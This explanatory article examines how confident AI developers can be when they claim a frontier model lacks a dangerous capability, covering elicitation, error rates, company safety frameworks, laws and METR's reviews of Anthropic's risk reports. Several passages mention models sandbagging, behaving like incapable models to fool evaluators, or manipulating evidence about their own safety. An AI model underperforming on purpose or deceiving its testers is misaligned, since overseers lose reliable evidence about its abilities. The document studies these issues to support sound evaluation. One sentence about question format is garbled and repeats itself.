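# How confident should developers be when they claim a frontier AI model lacks a dangerous capability?

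## What does it mean to say that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The skills that make such a model useful to a programmer or a biologist could also help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers have therefore published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that link a model's capabilities to the safeguards its developer must apply.

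A developer's framework sets capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, for instance the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer then tests each new model. If the model reaches a threshold, the developer may have to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more closely, monitor what users do with it, or keep it off the market. The developer can skip those steps if it concludes that the model does not reach the threshold, so it is important that this conclusion, called a rule-out claim, is correct.

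Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability comes mostly from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do in some area. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, describes three common ways to use them. A developer can compare a new model with an older one it already considers safe, and argue that the new model adds no danger if it scores lower. It can test for one skill that specialists think would-be attackers need but lack, such as the hands-on laboratory skills a novice would need to make a biological weapon. Or it can simulate a long stretch of an attack from beginning to end and see how far the model gets.

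No test measures an ability directly. A model that fails with a one-line prompt may succeed with a worked example, a tool for running code, or thirty more tries. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Much of this work goes into scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and correct its own mistakes.

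A hypothetical developer wants to know whether its new model could carry out a complete cyberattack by breaking into a company's network, moving from machine to machine and stealing a protected file. Its testers build a closed practice network, called a test range, and give the model a command line and common hacking tools. The model makes 100 attempts, each from a fresh start, and none succeeds. This is a null result, meaning that the dangerous capability did not appear in the test. The developer now wants to announce that the model lacks the capability.

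### The parts of a rule-out claim

The claim "the model cannot carry out a cyberattack" is too incomplete to be true or false. The developer also has to specify the ability, the actor using the model, the effort and tools available to that actor, the period the claim covers, and how sure the developer is.

To see why each part matters, suppose we knew everything about the invented model. With common tools, it regularly gets into the first machine on the network but never reaches the file. A novice working with it does no better. An experienced penetration tester (someone who breaks into networks with the owner's permission) can reach the file with its help. The novice can also reach it if given a scaffold that would take specialists three weeks to build. Eight months from now, someone will release an equivalent scaffold online for free.

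| Part changed | Claim | True? |
|---|---|---|
| None | A novice using the model with today's common tools cannot complete the attack | Yes |
| Ability | A novice using the model with today's common tools cannot get into the first machine | No |
| Actor | An experienced penetration tester using the model with today's common tools cannot complete the attack | No |
| Effort and tools | A novice using the model with a specialist scaffold cannot complete the attack | No |
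| Period | A novice using the model with common tools will not be able to complete the attack at any time in the next year | No |

The model's weights are the same in every row. The table leaves out how sure the developer is because that concerns the developer's knowledge. The developer has seen only 100 failures, so it could reasonably say it thinks the claim at the top of the table is true, but claiming certainty would be overreaching.

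The tools a model is given can greatly change how well it performs on a real test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an old but clear example. On a benchmark of buffer overflows, a kind of programming flaw that lets an attacker overwrite a program's memory, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. After the original test, the claim "this model can barely exploit buffer overflows" would have been true only of the model with its original scaffold.

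Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, generalises the point. A measured rate of harmful output belongs jointly to the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (the account of who might attack, and how) and the way the testers sampled their trials. Change any of these except the model and the number can move while the model stays as it was. Even the format of the questions has an effect: *Safety Under Scaffolding*, from 2026, found that *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026)

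*Safety Under Scaffolding* reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the format of the questions.

The choice of actor determines how hard the testers have to work. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test for misuse is informative only if the testers are better than the attacker at getting the model to do dangerous work. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs but doubt that testers can match a state. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but they lose these if someone steals or publishes the weights. Publication also lengthens the period the claim has to cover, because nobody can recall the model when someone builds a better scaffold.

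Developers can easily state the ability too broadly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This depends on two other claims, that the model would not help attackers with conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Our 100 failures are evidence about conventional attacks against one practice network. They are much weaker evidence about novel attacks, because the testers may not have thought to make those attacks possible on that network.

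### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can clear a dangerous model, usually because testers fail to find an ability the model has. The probability that they miss such an ability is the procedure's miss rate. Weak prompts, poor tools and too few attempts all raise it. So do refusals, if testers mistake them for inability, and sandbagging, where a model performs below its true ability on a test, either strategically or because someone trained it to. Even with flawless testing, a developer can clear a dangerous model if it tested for the wrong attack or set the threshold too high.

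The opposite error is to restrict a harmless model. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a model that lacks the ability tests positive for it. This can happen if the model memorised the solution from its training data, if the range contains a shortcut that no real network has, or if testers score a half-finished attack as a success. The range may also have no defenders to notice the intruder, so a real success there overstates what the model could do elsewhere.

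Reducing one error tends to increase the other. If our developer restricted every model that got into the first machine, it would miss fewer dangerous models but hold back more harmless ones. Kaur weighs the consequences of deploying an unsafe model against those of needless delay, and one may be much worse than the other.

### Three things called confidence

Suppose the developer now adds that it has "95% confidence" in its result. It could mean several quite different things.

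Confidence might mean a statistical confidence level, which is a property of the method used. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, a standard calculation gives an upper limit of about 3% on its success rate, at a 95% confidence level. If testers used this method repeatedly, the limit would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The limit applies only to attempts like those in the test, so it doesn't cover attempts with a better scaffold.

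Saying that a model lacks a dangerous capability might express a degree of belief, the probability a person assigns to that claim after weighing all the evidence. This probability depends on what the person believed beforehand. Suppose a procedure misses one in ten models that have the capability and never raises a false alarm. If 10 of 100 models have the capability, the procedure passes one of them and all 90 harmless models, so a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If 90 of the 100 have it, the same procedure passes nine of them and all 10 harmless models, and the chance rises to about 47%.

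Or it might mean that the supporting argument is strong. For Barrett and colleagues this requires that the deductive steps be valid and that the evidence clear a preset bar of credibility. They also look at how far the evidence moved anyone, and one of their measures is simply the probability of the claim after the evidence minus the probability before it. A manager who was 97% sure that the model was harmless before the test and 98% sure afterwards has a high degree of belief, but the test contributed one percentage point. A sceptic who moved from 50% to 90% got forty points out of the same 100 failures. (One of them may be reading the evidence badly, of course.)

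A claim can also contain a probability, which is easy to confuse with the confidence in the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. If a forecaster predicts sun, and past records show that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20, the 95% measures how reliable the forecasting is. It stays separate from the forecast even when the forecast is itself a probability. Likewise, our developer could say that it is 90% sure that the model succeeds in fewer than 3% of attempts, where the 3% describes the model and the 90% describes how far to trust the developer's reasoning.

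Developers can therefore choose between a strong claim ("the model cannot do this") and a weaker one ("it rarely does this") that they can hold with more confidence. The weaker claim may not be very reassuring, since an attacker who can make a thousand attempts doesn't need a high success rate. Developers also get less feedback than weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right and have done so thousands of times. A developer has few earlier rule-out claims to check, and the models keep changing.

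### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

Testers can show that a model is able to complete the attack by finding one setup in which it does, but to show that it cannot, they would have to exclude every setup, including those nobody has invented. Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations establish only lower bounds on ability, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything the model can do.

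Kaur quantifies the difference with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if the model has the ability than if it lacks it. Suppose the question is whether the model could produce the attack under any elicitation, and the procedure yields a spurious success once in 100 uses. A success that the testers can reproduce then has a ratio of 100 if we generously assume that a capable model would always succeed, and still has a ratio of 10 if a capable model would succeed only one time in ten. When successes are rare, a null result has a ratio of about 1, because even a capable model would usually fail, so it should hardly change the testers' beliefs.

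Null results are still useful. Kaur argues that they can be good evidence of how often a model succeeds under a fixed procedure, when successes would be common enough to notice. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, testers need only consider what human attackers could get the model to do. Failed attempts can support a claim that specifies the actor, tools and time period, but not an unqualified claim that the model "cannot" do something.

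Even the narrower claim depends on the model having tried. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability if it can draw every distinction its evaluator draws. Pushing such a model harder does not reveal the ability, though an evaluator that draws finer distinctions might. A developer that relies on behaviour alone must therefore assume that the model cooperated, and 100 failed attempts are no evidence that it did.

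## What confidence do company frameworks and laws ask for?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all published or revised frontier safety frameworks in 2025. None of them stated, as a probability, how sure the company must be before it declares that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 and still gives no such figure, and lawmakers in the EU, California and New York haven't set one. Companies write "unlikely" or "strong argument" instead, and their executives decide when the evidence is good enough.

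The wording still matters because it can settle in advance what a company will do when the evidence about a model is inconclusive, as it often is. Suppose the developer with 100 failed cyberattacks can't tell whether its testers tried hard enough. If it has promised to prove that the ability is absent, it must add safeguards. If it has promised to act only once tests prove the ability is present, it can release the model as it is. So a vague standard that puts the burden of proof on the developer can be stricter in practice than a demanding one that doesn't.

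### Anthropic's rule for unclear evidence

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. That version set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and called for a sixfold scaling buffer between the models under test and the capability threshold. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024, saying that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. Some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step, though the company thought it probably had not missed much as a result.

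From then on Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, set out how. Testers first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had fully assessed, which meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. If it was, the company had to do a full assessment and show that the model was "unlikely to reach" any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", which means improvements such as better scaffolds that a moderately resourced group could add.

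The showing had four parts:

- **Threats.** The company had to map the most likely and most consequential ways the ability could cause harm, and argue that it had left out none that carried substantial risk.
- **Tests.** It needed "strong evidence" that the model lacked the necessary skills, and it had to check that failures came from the model and not from a badly designed test.
- **Elicitation.** Its researchers had to try what a realistic attacker could try, including scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting, on a version of the model without the safety training that could hide the ability.
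- **Forecasts.** They had to estimate, informally, how much the results would improve before the next full assessment.

A bare count of 100 failures would satisfy none of these. The testers in the invented example did no fine-tuning and made no forecast. (Oddly, Anthropic's rule wouldn't have covered them anyway. The company had cyber operations on a list of abilities to investigate, with no threshold attached, and the current version has no separate cyber threshold either.)

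If Anthropic could not show that a model was below the threshold, it promised to act as though the model had passed it. It would apply the next set of safeguards, ASL-3, and check whether the model needed even stronger ones. If it couldn't put those safeguards in place at once, it would use interim measures. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. Anthropic expected to use this rule, and in a footnote it described a long period in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk.

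The policy never defined "unlikely" precisely. One executive might take it to mean a 30% chance and another 3%, and both would be using the word normally. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision and then informed the board. The standard was strict because, by default, doubt counted against release without safeguards.

### Why Anthropic gave up the rule

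By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to apply it. On February 10 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change when it announced version 3. The thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected, and the company described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are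 available by the time they finish.

Ambiguity alone doesn't explain the change, because under version 2.2 Anthropic could already respond to ambiguity by adding the safeguards. Anthropic reports that it did this for ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but the higher levels were the problem. As an example, it cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights against the most capable states. RAND considered that level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. Under the old default, Anthropic might have had to hold back a model just because it could not rule out a dangerous capability and could not build the required safeguards by itself.

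Anthropic had hoped that governments and competitors would join in by then. It had planned to persuade them with evidence that a threshold had been crossed, but its own uncertainty made that evidence weak, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

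This reasonably explains why the old promise was hard to keep, but it is a weaker argument for dropping the default at every level, including those where the company had shown it could implement the safeguards. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so little is lost in practice at the lower biological threshold. More is lost at the thresholds where wrongly ruling out a capability would do the most damage.

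### What the current policy asks for

Anthropic released version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July and still listed it as current in December. The policy's central standard is now a "strong argument". At the lower biological threshold, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing its weights. Because this claim is about harm, a developer can support it with safeguards even when the model has the dangerous capability.

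Anthropic thinks an argument about the risk of sabotage by AI systems themselves can start out simple and rest mostly on what the models cannot do, as long as the risk is "merely plausible". Later, the argument should add monitoring, limits on what the models can access, and evidence about their inclinations. Once AI systems can automate research, they may also produce much of the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic then wants "very high evidentiary standards" and careful attention to whether an AI system has manipulated the evidence. It asks for more rigour as the danger grows, but describes that rigour in words rather than numbers.

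All of these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It commits to making a strong argument only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In that case, it would delay development and deployment as needed. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. If a careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies, though the company says it may still choose to pause.

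Anthropic promises unconditionally to publish a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, the company must report the risk that remains after safeguards and whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the overall risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

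Anthropic must get outside review of a report if the model is past the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so heavy that readers cannot judge the conclusions for themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic added a requirement for outside review whenever the trust requests it. Anthropic describes the reports as quantifying risk, but its policy does not require a probability, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, uses "unlikely" or "very unlikely" in its main claims.

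Anthropic has also changed how it treats doubt. It now considers the threshold for automated AI research met "if we determine" either that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that AI progress is accelerating dramatically. For the second condition, the company must observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress, and it must be plausible that automation is largely responsible. Both figures define how much ability counts as dangerous, but not how sure the company must be that a model has it. As worded, the threshold isn't met if the company can't decide whether progress has doubled, whereas under version 2.2 the same doubt would have counted as meeting it.

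Anthropic has also revised its definition of the threshold. In February 2026, it defined the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. In April, it clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July, it excluded cases where AI tools only make up for a slowdown from other causes. A claim that a model "has not crossed the threshold" is therefore incomplete unless the developer specifies which version of the definition it used.

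The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gave the rewrite a mixed review in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Its reviewers welcome the added transparency and prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. But they note that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

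Other critics were less forgiving, arguing that the earlier versions read like an unconditional promise. If Anthropic had always meant its restraint to depend on its competitors, it could have said so in 2023. Employees and policymakers may have trusted the company because of that promise. Outsiders now get more to read, but if they find a risk report unpersuasive, they can no longer point to a rule that requires the company to act.

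### How OpenAI decides

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can automate complete operations against reasonably hardened targets, so the invented practice range would be a relevant test.

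OpenAI wants tests with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of capable models that a test flags, or one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged models that have the ability. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have the ability, and a test flags nine of them along with five models that lack it. Its recall is 90%, and its precision is 9 out of 14, or about 64%. Recall matters most for a rule-out claim, but OpenAI doesn't give a target figure for either.

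OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets a score for each in advance. A model that scores above it may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, then reviews the results. If the scores stay below the preset levels, the group may conclude that the model lacks the ability and recommend no further action. It can also order deeper work, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. OpenAI calls this a "holistic judgment". Its leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations.

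If the hypothetical developer worked this way and had set its threshold at one successful attack, the group could clear the model after 100 failed attempts. It could also refuse, on the grounds that the testers had used a poor scaffold. But OpenAI, unlike Anthropic until 2026, does not promise to treat an unclear case as dangerous.

OpenAI's views on elicitation are somewhat at odds with this. It tests models at their highest settings, with the best available scaffolds and almost no refusals, but regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. That is a good reason not to treat low scores as conclusive. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account, but not how much weight a score should then get. It is more specific about sandbagging, where it would either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or assume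 a conservative upper bound on the model's true performance.

In August 2026, OpenAI also applied its strictest security rules to its Astra model because the model might be Critical in cybersecurity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). More than three weeks later, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical. The company had said in August that it would develop the framework further.

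Once a model reaches High, the advisory group must be "confident" that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk before it recommends release. At Critical, the company halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the direction of the misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

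The level can also fall. If another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. So both OpenAI and Anthropic now let competitors' behaviour affect how much protection they require.

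### The other developers and xAI's two numbers

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) relied on tests meant to give early warning that a model was approaching a dangerous level of capability. If a model reached such a level, a company governance body had to judge a safety case adequate before general release. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) also began with quick tests, followed by deeper ones where a model did well. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate.

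Amazon and Meta placed more of the burden of proof on showing that a model is dangerous. Under its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025), Amazon would apply safeguards when evaluations demonstrated that a model had crossed a threshold. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) reserved its highest level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. That standard is demanding because it requires showing both that the model is sufficient for the attack and that no other available tool is.

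xAI, which makes the Grok models, did set numerical limits in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. To meet its criteria for deployment, a system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. It also had to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie.

Both limits apply to how often a system behaves badly, not to whether it has a dangerous ability. A model that knows how to make a weapon but refuses 97% of requests passes the first test. The limits also don't specify how sure xAI must be of the rate. A system that answers 4 of 100 restricted queries passes with a measured rate of 4%. But if those queries are a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 9% at a 95% confidence level. A developer that wanted to be 95% sure of staying below 1 in 20 would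 need a lower measured rate or many more queries.

| Framework | Standard | Who carries the burden | Numerical confidence | If the showing fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Model "unlikely to reach" a threshold | The company must show absence | None | Company treats the threshold as crossed |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | "Strong argument" that risk is contained | The company, but with binding force only in certain competitive situations | None | Company delays if a binding situation applies; otherwise it reports the remaining risk and executives decide |
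| OpenAI (April 2025) | Accurate tests and holistic judgement | Low scores can be enough to clear a model | None | Advisory group can order deeper tests or recommend safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | No alert from early-warning tests | Tests must raise an alert, then the company must argue for safety | None | No general release without an adequate safety case |
| Meta (February 2025) | Model does not "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Evidence must show danger | None | Company stops development at the highest level and withholds release at the next |
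| xAI (August 2025) | Bad behaviour stays below set rates | The company must show low rates | None; limits of 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 apply to behaviour | System does not meet the criteria for deployment |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Quick tests, then deeper assessment | Tests must flag the model first | None | Company pauses if it cannot mitigate the risk |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Evaluations do not show a crossed threshold | Evidence must show danger | None | No deployment without safeguards |

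### What the laws add

Anthropic notes that California, New York and the EU have begun to require developers to have frameworks for catastrophic risk, and it addresses those requirements in a separate compliance document. OpenAI also has a compliance document, which applies parts of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). A company's legal duties can therefore differ from its best-known policy.

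The EU goes into the most detail. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to decide in advance which risks they will accept and to go ahead with a model only if its risks meet that standard, which puts the burden of proof on them. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that testers drew out too little of the model's ability.

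The Code requires signatories to test with methods that are at least state of the art. The results must be reproducible, measure what the testers intended to measure, and carry over to conditions outside the test. Elicitation must match what realistic attackers could do and reduce the risk that the model is deceiving its testers. Our developer would have to defend its choice of scaffold and explain why a practice network with no defenders resembles a real one. It could still express its final risk estimate in words, because the Code accepts qualitative as well as quantitative estimates and sets no confidence level.

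California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds, and must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law has no rules on elicitation, margins or statistical method, but it does quantify harm. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, so a model could stay below OpenAI's thresholds and still pose a catastrophic risk under Californian law.

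SB 53 addresses confidence indirectly, by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. A company that announced "our model cannot carry out a cyberattack" after seeing it fail 100 times might have to explain why that statement was reasonable. The narrower statement "our model failed in 100 attempts with these tools" would be much easier to defend.

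New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's disclosure law. Even the stricter June version set no confidence level, and courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

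### How the frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which they based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing that process. Total scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so the low scores partly reflect gaps shared by all twelve frameworks.

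Almost none of the companies had set a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a figure for how much risk they would accept. Without one, a developer has no principled way to choose a confidence level. Suppose our developer would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model causes a catastrophic attack, and thinks that a capable model without extra safeguards would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing one. It could then accept a 1% chance of being wrong when it says that the model lacks the capability.

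The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company that tests carefully but writes vaguely scores poorly. They also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced the policy behind its score less than three months later.

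## How sure were developers of recent claims, and how did the claims hold up?

Developers claim that most new models lack certain dangerous capabilities, but outsiders can rarely check these claims. To do so, outsiders would need to know exactly what the developer claimed, how sure it was, what evidence it had and what happened afterwards. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which published risk reports in February and August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed parts of both reports and received unpublished material from Anthropic. As a result, Anthropic has received more detailed criticism than companies that disclose less.

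### A "very low" risk in February

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low", though its staff had not agreed on a specific likelihood. The worry is that AI systems could take over so much research that progress in weapons, energy or AI itself speeds up abruptly. That could upset the balance of power between countries or give AI systems with dangerous goals access to new technology. Anthropic thought several times as much value could be at stake as in the other threats it considered.

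Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model, was not at or very close to the point of fully automating research in important fields. It used AI research as a stand-in for the other fields because it understood that one best. Its other models were weaker, so it concluded that the risk from all of them was very low. The argument didn't rely on any safeguards, so the conclusion depended entirely on ruling out the capability.

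Automated tests gave the claim little support. Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems on average, and it reached or approached the maximum score on most tasks in one of Anthropic's internal research suites. It scored 0.613 on a second suite, above the 0.6 cutoff that the suite's designer had chosen, so that test could no longer rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher.

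Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its own staff. It asked 16 technical employees whether they thought it more than 50% likely that, with better scaffolding and tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them did. They said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know the organisation well enough to set priorities.

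METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepts that the risk was very low but finds the published evidence inadequate to establish it. The main problem was the set of answers offered in Anthropic's employee survey. All 16 respondents chose the lowest one, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which an employee would have picked whether they thought the chance was 45% or one in a thousand. METR also thought 16 responses were too few, but more responses to the same survey would still have left a range of 0 to 50%. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

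Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But METR found that one of the five never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some after a follow-up, and one didn't say.

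METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these employees, and rated the follow-ups a minor issue.

 Even so, Anthropic questioned only the alarming answers. An employee who misread the question and gave too reassuring an answer would have heard nothing.

METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately, citing its experience with randomised trials. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. This suggests that the impressions Anthropic's staff had of Opus 4.6 could be quite wrong in either direction. Because the programmers overestimated the tools, the trial doesn't suggest that the staff underrated the model.

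Another objection was that showing a model can't replace every researcher doesn't show that the risk is very low. AI systems might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still choose the direction of research. METR thought this could speed up AI progress enormously and bring on the dangers Anthropic described, even though it would fall short of full automation.

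METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence. METR's own tests had found the model too weak, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a scientific field. Such reports would be hard to suppress, so their absence is some evidence for the claim. Anthropic's claim was probably true, but much of this evidence didn't exist in February, and Anthropic had not yet shown that the claim was true.

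In February, Anthropic supported its conclusion partly with a low-confidence best estimate that its models had improved at a fairly steady rate over the previous year. METR later found instead that the rate had risen sharply after October 2025, four months before Anthropic's report.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next assessment of this threat on 14 August 2026, covering models up to 15 July. By then, the relevant threshold in the policy was a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast as it would be without AI.

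*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public claim with the less definite version it gave METR. Anthropic wrote publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". It told METR that its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

These statements don't contradict each other. Someone can write "not yet" whether they are 60% or 99% sure that a number is below two. Readers would want to respond differently in the two cases, but they couldn't tell from the public wording which one applied. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

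In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the doubling, its "early warning threshold", when it wrote the report.

METR published a broader study on the same day, about Anthropic's progress as of October. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main statistical analysis gave a speed-up of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most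 of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Benchmarks like these could not have shown whether the speed-up was above or below two.

The choice of baseline adds to the difficulty. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. METR's baseline included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. If the fastest earlier rate was, say, 25% higher than METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 would be about 1.5 under the policy's definition.

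Surveys of staff can't settle the matter because they measure staff productivity rather than overall progress. In February, the median respondent reported a 100% gain in productivity. By October, employees in informal polls estimated their speed-up at about twelvefold. In a simple model by Cotra, researchers' labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, so the speed-up in finding them is the square root of the speed-up in labour. Doubling everyone's productivity would therefore produce better algorithms only about 1.4 times as fast. Overall progress would speed up by even less, because some of it comes from larger training runs. Cotra estimates that AI must speed up researchers four to nine times to double the pace of overall progress.

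Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

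| Statement | What it covers | Comparison | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 14 August | Models up to 15 July | Research speed with and without AI | Not yet doubled |
| METR's review, 5 November | Models up to 15 July | Anthropic's threshold | Plausibly crossed already |
| METR's broader study, 5 November | Progress as of October | Rate from March 2024 to October 2025 | Probably about doubled |
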